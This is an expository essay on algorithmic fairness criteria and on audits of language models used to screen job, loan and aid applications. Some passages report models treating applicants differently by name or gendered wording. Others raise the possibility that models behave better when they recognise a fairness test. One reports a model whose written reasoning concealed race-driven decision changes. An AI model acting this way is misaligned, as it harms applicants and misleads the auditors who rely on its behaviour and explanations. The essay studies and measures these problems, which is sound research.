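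Another reply is that people got their coins at random, whereas injustice has shaped many people's chances of repaying a loan or staying out of jail. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a parole board that knows that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. If the board keeps them in prison longer for that reason, its prediction may be accurate, but it uses a wrong they suffered as grounds for treating them worse. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. This is a serious objection to the board's decision, but equal error rates would not answer it, because the board could have the same error rates for Black and white prisoners and still hold the abused prisoners longer.

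### One threshold, unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel explain why a rule that treats equally risky people alike usually produces unequal error rates between groups. Suppose a court jails every defendant whose risk of committing a violent crime is above some threshold. If society would accept jailing four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. Suppose also that there are two groups of 200 defendants and that their estimated risks are correct.

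| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 30% risk (jailed) | 100 | 50 |
| People with a 10% risk (released) | 100 | 150 |
| Jailed people who would not have reoffended | 70 | 35 |
| All people who would not have reoffended | 160 | 170 |
| False positive rate | 44% | 21% |

A court can apply the same rule to everyone and still have a false positive rate twice as high for one group as for another. Discrimination would show up in how risky a person must be before the court jails them, but an error rate also averages in people far from that threshold. Economists call this problem inframarginality.

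In Broward County, the Florida county in the COMPAS dispute, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If 25% is the right risk threshold for jailing defendants there, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the best way to equalise false positive rates is to set the threshold at 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their 2018 text reverses these two figures, but only this order fits their explanation.) The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. They argue that this could harm both groups, because some white defendants would go to jail needlessly and, if most violent crime happens within communities, Black communities would suffer more of it.

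A court could also equalise the false positive rates by using less informative risk scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this by merging low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores were barely better than random, ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76%.

A group's false positive rate can fall even when the group is treated worse. Suppose a court jails 200 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. Police then start arresting Black residents for minor drug offences. If these arrests bring in another 1,000 people who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 10%.

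Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, suggests that equal false positive rates seem important partly because the phrase sounds like calibration.

The case against equal error rates also has a weakness, because it depends on accurate estimates of risk. If police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, a single threshold for the risk of recorded rearrest is a stricter standard for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this problem has no easy solution when arrests and convictions are the only records. One partial remedy is to predict arrests for violent offences, because researchers believe those arrests are less distorted. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that different thresholds could be right if jail does more harm to one group than to another.

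### Unequal errors as evidence

Hellman agrees that unequal error rates do not make a system unfair, but treats them as a reason to suspect that it is. In Hellman's view, predictive values help a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but deciding what to do also means weighing two possible mistakes against each other. For example, airport staff search many harmless passengers to avoid missing one terrorist, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent person.

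The ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate may indicate how a system balances the two kinds of error. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though the court would rather jail a harmless Black defendant than free a dangerous one, and has the opposite preference for white defendants.

Hellman then warns that this appearance is misleading, because the ratio also depends on how much evidence of risk there is about each group. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the ratio would be very different from the one for 100 strong suspects, even under the same standard of proof. So the ratio alone cannot show whether the groups are treated fairly. If the ratio differs greatly between groups, officials should spend more on checking the records, and hesitate before relying on accurate records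 that reflect an earlier injustice.

Hedden also allows that failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. That evidence is weaker the more often fair systems fail the criterion too. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that for a broad class of calibrated models, error rates must differ whenever the groups' base rates do. A tester who finds unequal error rates in such a model may therefore have learned little more than that the base rates differ. A gap is more informative if it is much larger than the base rates would produce, or in the opposite direction. For COMPAS, the base rates were enough to produce most of the gap in false positive rates.

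### What calibration misses

The coin example doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but a lender can satisfy calibration while turning away people who would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for loans. In the north of the town, 90% of applicants of each race would repay, and in the south 70% would. The south is home to 800 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white applicants. The bank lends only to people who score at least 0.8, so it refuses everyone in the south.

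These scores are calibrated by race. But if the bank looked at incomes, it would find that among southern applicants of each race, 60% have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. By ignoring incomes, it turns away 480 Black applicants and 120 white applicants who are as likely to repay as the northerners it accepts.

A bank might do this deliberately, as in redlining, or because nobody thought to include incomes. A calibration test cannot detect the problem either way, because it compares scores with repayments and does not check what other information the bank could have used. The test is also easy to pass. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings ordinary training produces calibration for each group without any effort to be fair.

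According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could make it more accurate for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. This bank's model would be unfair by this standard. To apply it, a tester has to know what other models were possible.

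Fairness may not require calibration either. Hedden argues for it because without it, the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women who scored seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. What a seven indicates about a Black woman therefore depends on whether the judge compares her with other Black defendants or with other women, and her age group and neighbourhood offer further comparisons.

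Only perfect predictions can be calibrated for every possible group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong can themselves be defined as a group. Hu concludes that calibration for a few chosen groups cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for every individual.

Miscalibration can still do harm, since a judge who took those scores at face value would have jailed women who were less risky than some of the men released. Wisconsin therefore uses separate assessment tools for women and men. Some people consider it unfair in itself to take sex into account, so calibration conflicts with another plausible requirement. Hedden would be inclined to give up the ban on using group membership rather than calibration. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which miscalibration between groups is unfair and another in which it is not,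 and the difference depends on how the scores affect people's interests.

### Base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defends base rate tracking, an alternative first proposed in 2022. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 50% of one group and 20% of another reoffend, the average scores should differ by 0.3. A larger gap would exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a smaller one would understate it.

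Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, detects a fault that a weak form of calibration misses. The weak form requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, even if that rate doesn't match the score. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.9 and everyone in the other scores 0.1, although 50% and 40% reoffend. The system satisfies the weak form trivially, because no score occurs in both groups. It fails base rate tracking, because the average scores differ by 0.8 and the base rates by only 0.1. *Reevaluating COMPAS* reports that the COMPAS scores satisfy weak calibration but depart significantly from base rate tracking on four measures.

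Full calibration also requires the frequency to match the score. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show that any fully calibrated system satisfies base rate tracking, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. The coin predictor therefore satisfies base rate tracking, with an average score of 0.5 in each room, so Hedden's example gives no reason to reject Eva's criterion. But the bank that uses only postcodes also satisfies it.

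The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether groups that differ in risk must always get different scores. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people think the screening is fair because it covers everyone.

Base rate tracking also conflicts with equalised odds. Stewart and colleagues prove that a system can satisfy both only if the base rates are equal or the scores are perfect. They use the version of equalised odds for scores, which makes the average score of people without the outcome, x, and of people with it, y, the same in every group. Let p be a group's base rate. The group's average score is (1 − p)x + py, so the amount by which it exceeds the base rate is:

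(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(1 + x − y)

Base rate tracking requires this amount to be the same in both groups. Equalised odds already makes x and y each the same in both groups, so p(1 + x − y) must be the same too. This means that either the base rates are equal or 1 + x − y is zero, which is possible only if prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1).

For example, let x be 0.3 and y be 0.8 in two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%. The average scores are then 0.55 and 0.40, a gap of 0.15, but base rate tracking requires a gap of 0.30. Stewart and colleagues prove the same result for the version of base rate tracking that compares ratios instead of differences.

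Anyone who thinks fairness requires equal error rates therefore cannot avoid the conflict by replacing calibration with this weaker condition. Hedden avoids it by denying that fairness requires equal error rates. The conflict can also be avoided by applying one criterion to the scores and another to the decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) used this approach in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* to eliminate the differences in COMPAS error rates while keeping the scores calibrated, and Stewart and colleagues note that it would also work for base rate tracking.

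### Judging the institution

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that the dilemma comes from judging a decision in isolation. For example, a college can hold every applicant to the same academic standard and still pass on the effects of unequal schools. Green calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness. The alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, judges whether using an algorithm reduces social inequality in practice. It leads to reforms that reduce the disparities that feed into a decision and reforms that reduce the harm to people it goes against.

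Both reforms make the theorems matter less. Smaller disparities bring the base rates closer together, and a false positive does less damage if it leads to a text-message reminder instead of jail.

Hedden also recommends changing the policies around a predictor, while still defending the predictor itself. A congestion charge takes a larger share of income from poor drivers than from rich ones, but a city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate predictor and change the bail rules or the tax code. Hedden admits that such reforms may be politically impossible, and that the companies designing predictors often have no power to make them. In some of those cases, there is good reason to modify or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself.

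The objection to Green's proposal is that it does not give testers a measure. An official with the right records can quickly calculate a false positive rate, but no formula shows whether a bail system has made a county less oppressive. A software vendor could also reasonably object if its product failed a test because of the local schools. The official could count the people in each group who lose a job or a home after being jailed, and compare the counts from before and after the court adopts the software. But she would have to separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed, and someone would still have to decide which differences are unjust.

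In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so a measure of those properties can be precise without measuring what matters for fairness.

In *Fairness and non discrimination*, Hinsch uses equal predictive values to determine whether a procedure discriminates and, separately, principles of distributive justice to determine whether its burdens are acceptable. A tester can measure predictive values, but the coin predictor would fail this test because its values are 75% for one group and 60% for the other.

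### Choosing a test

A county that is choosing a test for bail software would measure different things depending on which view it accepted.

| View | What to measure | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden | Calibration, and perhaps whether the inputs include race or proxies for it | Probably unfair predictions; unequal error rates only call for a closer look |
| Viganò and colleagues | Error rates, alongside the benefits of predicting | Possible unfairness, if equal rates turn out to be a condition |
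| Hellman | The ratio of false positive to false negative rates | A reason to check the records and the history behind them |
| Eva | The gap in average scores against the gap in base rates | Unfair scores |
| Corbett-Davies and Goel | Whether one risk threshold applies to everyone, and whether the scores use all the relevant information | Some people face a stricter standard than others |
| Green | What happens to people once the court uses the software | A reason to change the institution, or not to use the software |

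Most of these measures require outcome data, which the county has only for defendants it released. It could compare selection rates for all defendants, but as Hedden points out, even a perfectly accurate predictor would select unequal shares of two groups if their base rates differed.

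## Tests that change one characteristic and hold the rest fixed

Selection rates and error rates describe groups, so they cannot show whether a particular woman would have got the interview if she had been a man. To find out, a tester has to compare her with similar men or with a hypothetical male version of her. Some of these comparisons don't need data on how people performed in the job, so an employer can make them even for applicants it never hired. But the tester has to decide what to change and what to hold fixed.

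### Who counts as similar

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call a system fair if it treats similar people similarly, a criterion known as individual fairness. Their definition uses two distances. For any two people x and y, d(x, y) is how different they are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people with little in common. D(Mx, My) is how differently the system M treats them. The system may decide partly by lottery, so Mx stands for person x's chances of each outcome. A fair system satisfies this inequality for every pair of people:

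D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

In a yes-or-no decision, D is the gap between the two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Any pass mark breaks this rule, since it separates near-identical applicants. A lottery whose odds rise gradually with qualifications can satisfy it, though few employers would like telling applicants that they were rejected by chance. Giving everyone the same chance also satisfies the rule. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the most useful system that obeys the rule, which a computer can find by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

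The difficulty is choosing the distance d. Suppose a college counts every 100 points of exam score as a distance of 0.1. An applicant with 1,200 points from a poor school and one with 1,300 from a rich school may then have chances of admission that differ by up to ten percentage points. If the college first adds 100 points to scores from poor schools, the distance between the two applicants is zero and their chances must be equal. The college can satisfy the inequality with either distance, so satisfying it doesn't show which distance is right. Choosing between them raises the earlier dispute about whether to take records at face value.

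Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the metric is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want the metric to be public and open to debate, and expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score the similarity of a small sample of pairs. No sample can guarantee that the inequality holds for every pair, so this method aims for a weaker guarantee. The panel's prejudices could still affect its scores.

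### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with herself. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Working out what would have happened requires a causal model, such as this one for car insurance, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

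In this example, members of one racial group buy red cars more often than other people. Aggressive drivers also like red cars and have more accidents. Race has no effect on accidents. The insurer can see a driver's race and car but not her aggressiveness.

Suppose the insurer rates every car for redness, and a car's redness always equals its owner's aggressiveness plus one extra point if she belongs to the group. A driver from the group has a car with a redness of 3. The calculation takes three steps:

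1. Use what the insurer can see to work out what it can't. Her aggressiveness must be 2.
2. Change her race in the model and leave her aggressiveness alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on race. Her car would have had a redness of 2.

An insurer that prices by redness charges her for a 3, but would have charged her for a 2 if she were not in the group, so its price is unfair. An insurer that subtracts the extra point for members of the group charges her for a 2 whether or not she belongs to it. The insurer has to use her race to make that correction, so deleting race from the data causes the unfairness here.

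If racial discrimination by employers makes it harder for some people to repay loans, race is a cause of default, and even a perfect forecast of default fails this criterion. Kusner and colleagues would base the decision only on things that race does not influence. They argue that this makes the conflict between error rates and predictive values irrelevant, because the goal is no longer to match an outcome whose base rate differs by race.

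Designing a model to pass this kind of test also makes it somewhat less accurate. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex had affected both entrance exam scores and earlier grades, so they could not safely use either directly. Instead, they estimated a hidden quantity they called knowledge, which they assumed was independent of race and sex. The typical error of the predictions was 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that ignored race and sex and 0.873 for one that used all the variables.

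Nobody can observe this hidden knowledge, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to refute, even with experiments on every variable. Two developers who draw different diagrams can therefore disagree about whether the same system is fair, and more data may not settle the disagreement.

### Whether race or sex is a separate switch

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagrams themselves. Anyone who draws a causal diagram assumes that one arrow could be changed without changing the others, a property called modularity. They argue that race and sex lack this property, because many of the supposed effects of race and sex are part of what race and sex are.

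Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A causal analyst holds the choice of department fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that society treats mathematics as a male subject and that this association is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. They argue that an analyst who removes that association is no longer studying sex as it exists in our world.

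They compare this to looking for the effect of being Catholic after subtracting the Mass, the pope and belief in the resurrection. A particular Catholic may skip Mass, but Catholicism without any of these things would be a different religion. They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no social meaning. If that is right, a test that removes the social meaning of sex also removes what made the discrimination wrong.

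In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that society constructs race but argue that race can still be a cause. Suppose a trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red. Nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade, such as crimson, yet the bird still pecks because the object is red. In the same way, an experimenter can change race by changing one of the things that make it up, such as a name. The experimenter still has to state which features count as part of race, and other people can challenge that list. Mossé and colleagues want to preserve the causal view of discrimination partly because courts rely on it. In a 2020 decision on sex discrimination at work, the US Supreme Court described a test in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

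Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that a causal study need not hold everything else equal. A researcher studying whether prosecutors charge Black people more readily could compare a Black and a white suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. She could also compare a Black suspect arrested in Brownsville with a white suspect arrested on the rich and largely white Upper East Side. Both comparisons measure an effect of race, but they reflect different views of what race includes.

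Whether other traits are held fixed can decide the result. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. There was no detectable preference when the candidates' other traits were equal, but there was one when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society. *Counterfactual Situation Testing (2023)* applies a similar idea to individual complaints by letting a person's other attributes change along with the protected characteristic before looking for comparable people.

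These replies justify the experiments, but much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point still holds. An employer may treat Emily and Lakisha alike when their résumés are otherwise identical, but still penalise the schools, neighbourhoods and career paths that are more common among Black applicants.

Some testers avoid both the similarity metric and the causal diagram by checking only whether a working system's decision changes when certain inputs do. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sets an applicant's protected characteristics and their proxies to the advantaged group's values, scores the applicant again and flags the decision if it changes. This requires only access to the system, but someone must still sort the inputs into proxies and genuine qualifications, and the test misses any proxy that person overlooks.

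### How a correspondence test works

Researchers used this approach to test people long before they used it to test software. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered audits of how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a later study in which Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 people to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers were similar in age, education and dress, and they followed a script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their final offers to white men. The researchers did not try to remove differences in accent, which makes sense if accent is part of what people perceive as race.

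A correspondence test replaces the actors with written applications:

1. Write a realistic application without a name.
2. Choose several names that people strongly associate with each group, so that one unusual name can't decide the result.
3. Make versions that differ only in the name.
4. Send them to employers, assigning the names at random.
5. Record which versions get a reply, and compare the groups.

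In the best-known example, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal, an advantage equivalent to eight extra years of experience. More recently, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

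Even a well-run experiment of this kind measures reactions to names. Some employers may not have noticed the name, which would hide part of the effect, while others may have taken it as a sign of social class. *Testing discrimination in practice* therefore treats most such studies as tests of blindness, which check whether the decision-maker directly uses the characteristic.

The method suits language models because a researcher can show a model the same résumé under two names in separate requests, and the model won't remember the first. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs, asking each of 14 models for a yes or a no. Only pairs with different answers can show an effect of the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers to 1,396 pairs, choosing the white name in 953 and the Black name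 in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

### Why the results point in both directions

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models to favour white names significantly. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a strict correction for testing so many models. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to favour men, while most of the others favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the old bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023.

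The answer also depends on what the researcher asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into male and female versions for six ethnic groups and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 a year more for the male versions. A model could therefore invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less.

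These versions differed in wording as well as name. A woman might be described as "understanding" and a "people manager", while the man with the same career was "technical" and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues tested the wording and the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately in a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male wording raised the salary for every model in both roles. The male name line raised it for three models acting as ordinary recruiters but for only one acting as a senior expert. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, so a study that changed only names would have missed the rest.

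Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that the results depend on the format of the test. Lukk asked 14 models to assess appeals for charitable aid. The models favoured minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side. The disparities were small, but several times larger when Lukk disguised the purpose of the test. When appeals differed only in the name, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally.

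### Forty thousand requests and no clear gap

Comparing studies that differ in their models, applications, cues and questions all at once cannot show which difference matters. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, therefore varied the format but kept the applications the same to test whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, two that anyone can download (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each field, they put 40 names on each of 12 made-up applications, with five names for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups.

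The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four. Some sets contained the same application under four names, which makes the purpose of the test obvious. The disguised sets contained applications of different quality, and Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position in the list.

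Before collecting data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women with men. One or two of the 36 would normally look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction, after which none was significant. They did not find the reversal either. In hiring, the difference between the effect of a Black name on ratings and on rankings was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

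Some of the uncorrected results favor Black names. These names raised hiring ratings by 0.047 points, about half the 0.090 that Lukk reported, and the confidence interval barely excludes zero. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could take this as a small but consistent advantage. However, the gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points against Black names, and its interval included zero.

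A result like this means little unless the test could have found a disparity. So Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

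The analysis reliably detects the two larger disparities but cannot distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The published effects in dispute are about the same size as the smaller two.

They also calculated the smallest real gap that each part of the study would detect four times out of five.

| Field | Ratings (points out of 5) | Disguised rankings (places out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.074 |
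| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

The hiring figure for rankings includes 12,000 applications that the researchers added after seeing that their first estimate was too imprecise. With these, they could rule out a gap of more than 0.052 places between Black and white names. Lukk's largest ranking penalty was 0.067 places, for Asian names, so the study excludes a penalty of that size for Black applicants in hiring. In lending and triage, it can neither detect nor exclude a penalty that large. For hiring ratings, a gap of up to 0.084 points remains possible.

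The order of the list affected rankings about as much as race or sex did. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The estimates are too uncertain to say that position matters more. But a tester who always listed the white applicant first would have created a racial disparity even if race itself had no effect.

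Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points. They then found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to 0.01.

### When the model recognises the test

The models tied the applicants in every obvious set, where one application appeared under four names. These ties don't establish that the models are fair, because the models also tied all the sets whose applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and the applications were otherwise the same.

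Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models their earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. In open-ended answers, the models described 89% of the obvious sets as tests of fairness or bias but identified only 2% of the disguised racial comparisons. When given a list of possible purposes, they chose the fairness test for every obvious set. The list itself seems to have prompted many of these answers, because the models also chose the fairness test for 74% of disguised sets that contained no demographic comparison.

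A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in actual use. But the obvious sets were both recognisable and identical in content, so we can't tell which caused the ties. The ties therefore don't show that the models are fair or that they were hiding a bias, and all the evidence on rankings comes from the disguised sets.

Many earlier studies forced the models to choose a strict order, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not. This difference may explain part of Lukk's reversal. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original appeals through their five models, both effects were in the published direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The cause could therefore be something about the charity appeals themselves, which Vohra and Ravikiran offer as a conjecture.

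Sample size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. This study and the one by Gao and colleagues both tested Qwen3.5. Gao and colleagues found a gap of about one percentage point in favour of Black names from 24,024 pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran had 480 hiring ratings from the model, which slightly favoured Black names but did not establish a difference. Their 12 hiring applications may also have included few borderline cases, where a name is most likely to change a yes-or-no decision.

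### Adding a realistic employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models can pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. They found almost no bias when they used short hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate. They then kept these instructions and added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every bias that emerged favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

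When the prompt included details from the technology company Meta, the gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 points for one open model, Mistral Small. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of applicants. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the praise of diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but deleting it made little difference. It was hard to predict which prompts would produce a bias.

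The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An employer who reviewed those explanations would have seen only ordinary comments about qualifications.

Even with names removed from the résumés, the models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over members of groups from Georgetown or Emory. A college also signals things other than race, so Karvonen and Marks examined the internal activity of several open models. Using a separate set of invented cases, they found the pattern of activity that distinguishes Black from white people and held it at a neutral midpoint. This greatly reduced the college gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race. Across all their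 tests, the same method brought racial and gender gaps below 2.5 points.

These results don't contradict those of Vohra and Ravikiran, whose instructions were a few plain sentences with no company description or quota. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts. But Karvonen and Marks tested older models, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. Vohra and Ravikiran's newer models might do better when the prompt describes a realistic employer, but their study did not test this.

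### What a null result supports

Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models 12 invented résumés under 40 names, with brief instructions, and found no gap between Black and white names larger than 0.084 points in ratings or 0.052 places in disguised rankings. The result does not extend to applicants who reveal their race through dialect or a photograph, or to an employer with a longer prompt. An employer that wants to know about its own system has to test its own prompt, with its own job descriptions and the kinds of cue its applicants really give, and report the smallest gap the test could have found.

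This kind of test measures only the effect of what the tester changed. Suppose a model gives lower scores to everyone with a two-year career break, and most people with such breaks are mothers. Both versions of each test résumé contain the same break, so the model lowers both scores equally and passes the test.

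## What the result of a fairness test can establish

When an employer's system passes a fairness test, the tester has found only that a disparity was smaller than a chosen limit on a certain date, for certain people and according to certain records. An employer who then tells applicants that the system is fair is also assuming that the sample was large enough, that missing data did not hide a disparity, that the tester compared the right groups, that the records were correct, and that the system still works the same way. Any of these assumptions can be false without changing the test result. A failed test does not prove unfairness either, because chance or a legitimate difference between groups can produce a disparity.

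### Small samples

Suppose a system selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.80, which just passes the four-fifths rule. Another 200 applicants from the same population would give a somewhat different ratio, simply because different people applied. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a ratio, the usual method works with logarithms, and the standard error of the logarithm here is:

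√(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) ≈ 0.158

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.31, so the interval runs from 0.80 × e^(−0.31) to 0.80 × e^(0.31), or from 0.59 to 1.09. The true ratio could plausibly be as low as 0.59, or women could be doing slightly better than men.

| Men and women tested | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
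| 1,000 of each | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 of each | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

With at least 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the tester can be confident that the system selects women less often. Even with 10,000 of each, the tester cannot tell whether the true ratio of women's selection rate to men's is above or below 0.8, because the ratio is so close to that threshold.

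Among the first 200 people, 40% of the women and 50% of the men passed. Reporting that result doesn't require an interval, which is about how the system would treat future applicants.

Small samples can mislead in either direction, depending on the rule. A system that selects half of each group in the long run would fail the four-fifths rule about one time in nine in a test of 100 men and 100 women. If it selected a tenth of each group, it would fail more than half the time, because a few more or fewer selections make a big difference to a low rate. But a tester who looks only for a statistically significant difference would find none if the system selected 40 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. An employer could make that kind of test easier to pass by testing fewer people.

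It is more honest to set a tolerance in advance and allow a third result, "inconclusive". Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tried this in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. They ran audits, which are fairness tests done to hold an organisation to account, on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The auditor submitted one person's details at a time, saw only a yes or a no, and compared how well two explanations fitted the answers so far: a gap between men and women of up to five percentage points, or a larger gap. The auditor stopped when one explanation fitted much better, after 4,000 people, or when nobody was left to test. The table gives results from 20 runs for one type of model on two datasets.

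| What the auditor compared | True gap | Found a violation | Found compliance | Inconclusive | Average number tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, Adult benchmark data | 17.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| Selection rates, 2018 California survey data | 9.2 points | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| Share of high earners found, Adult benchmark data | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
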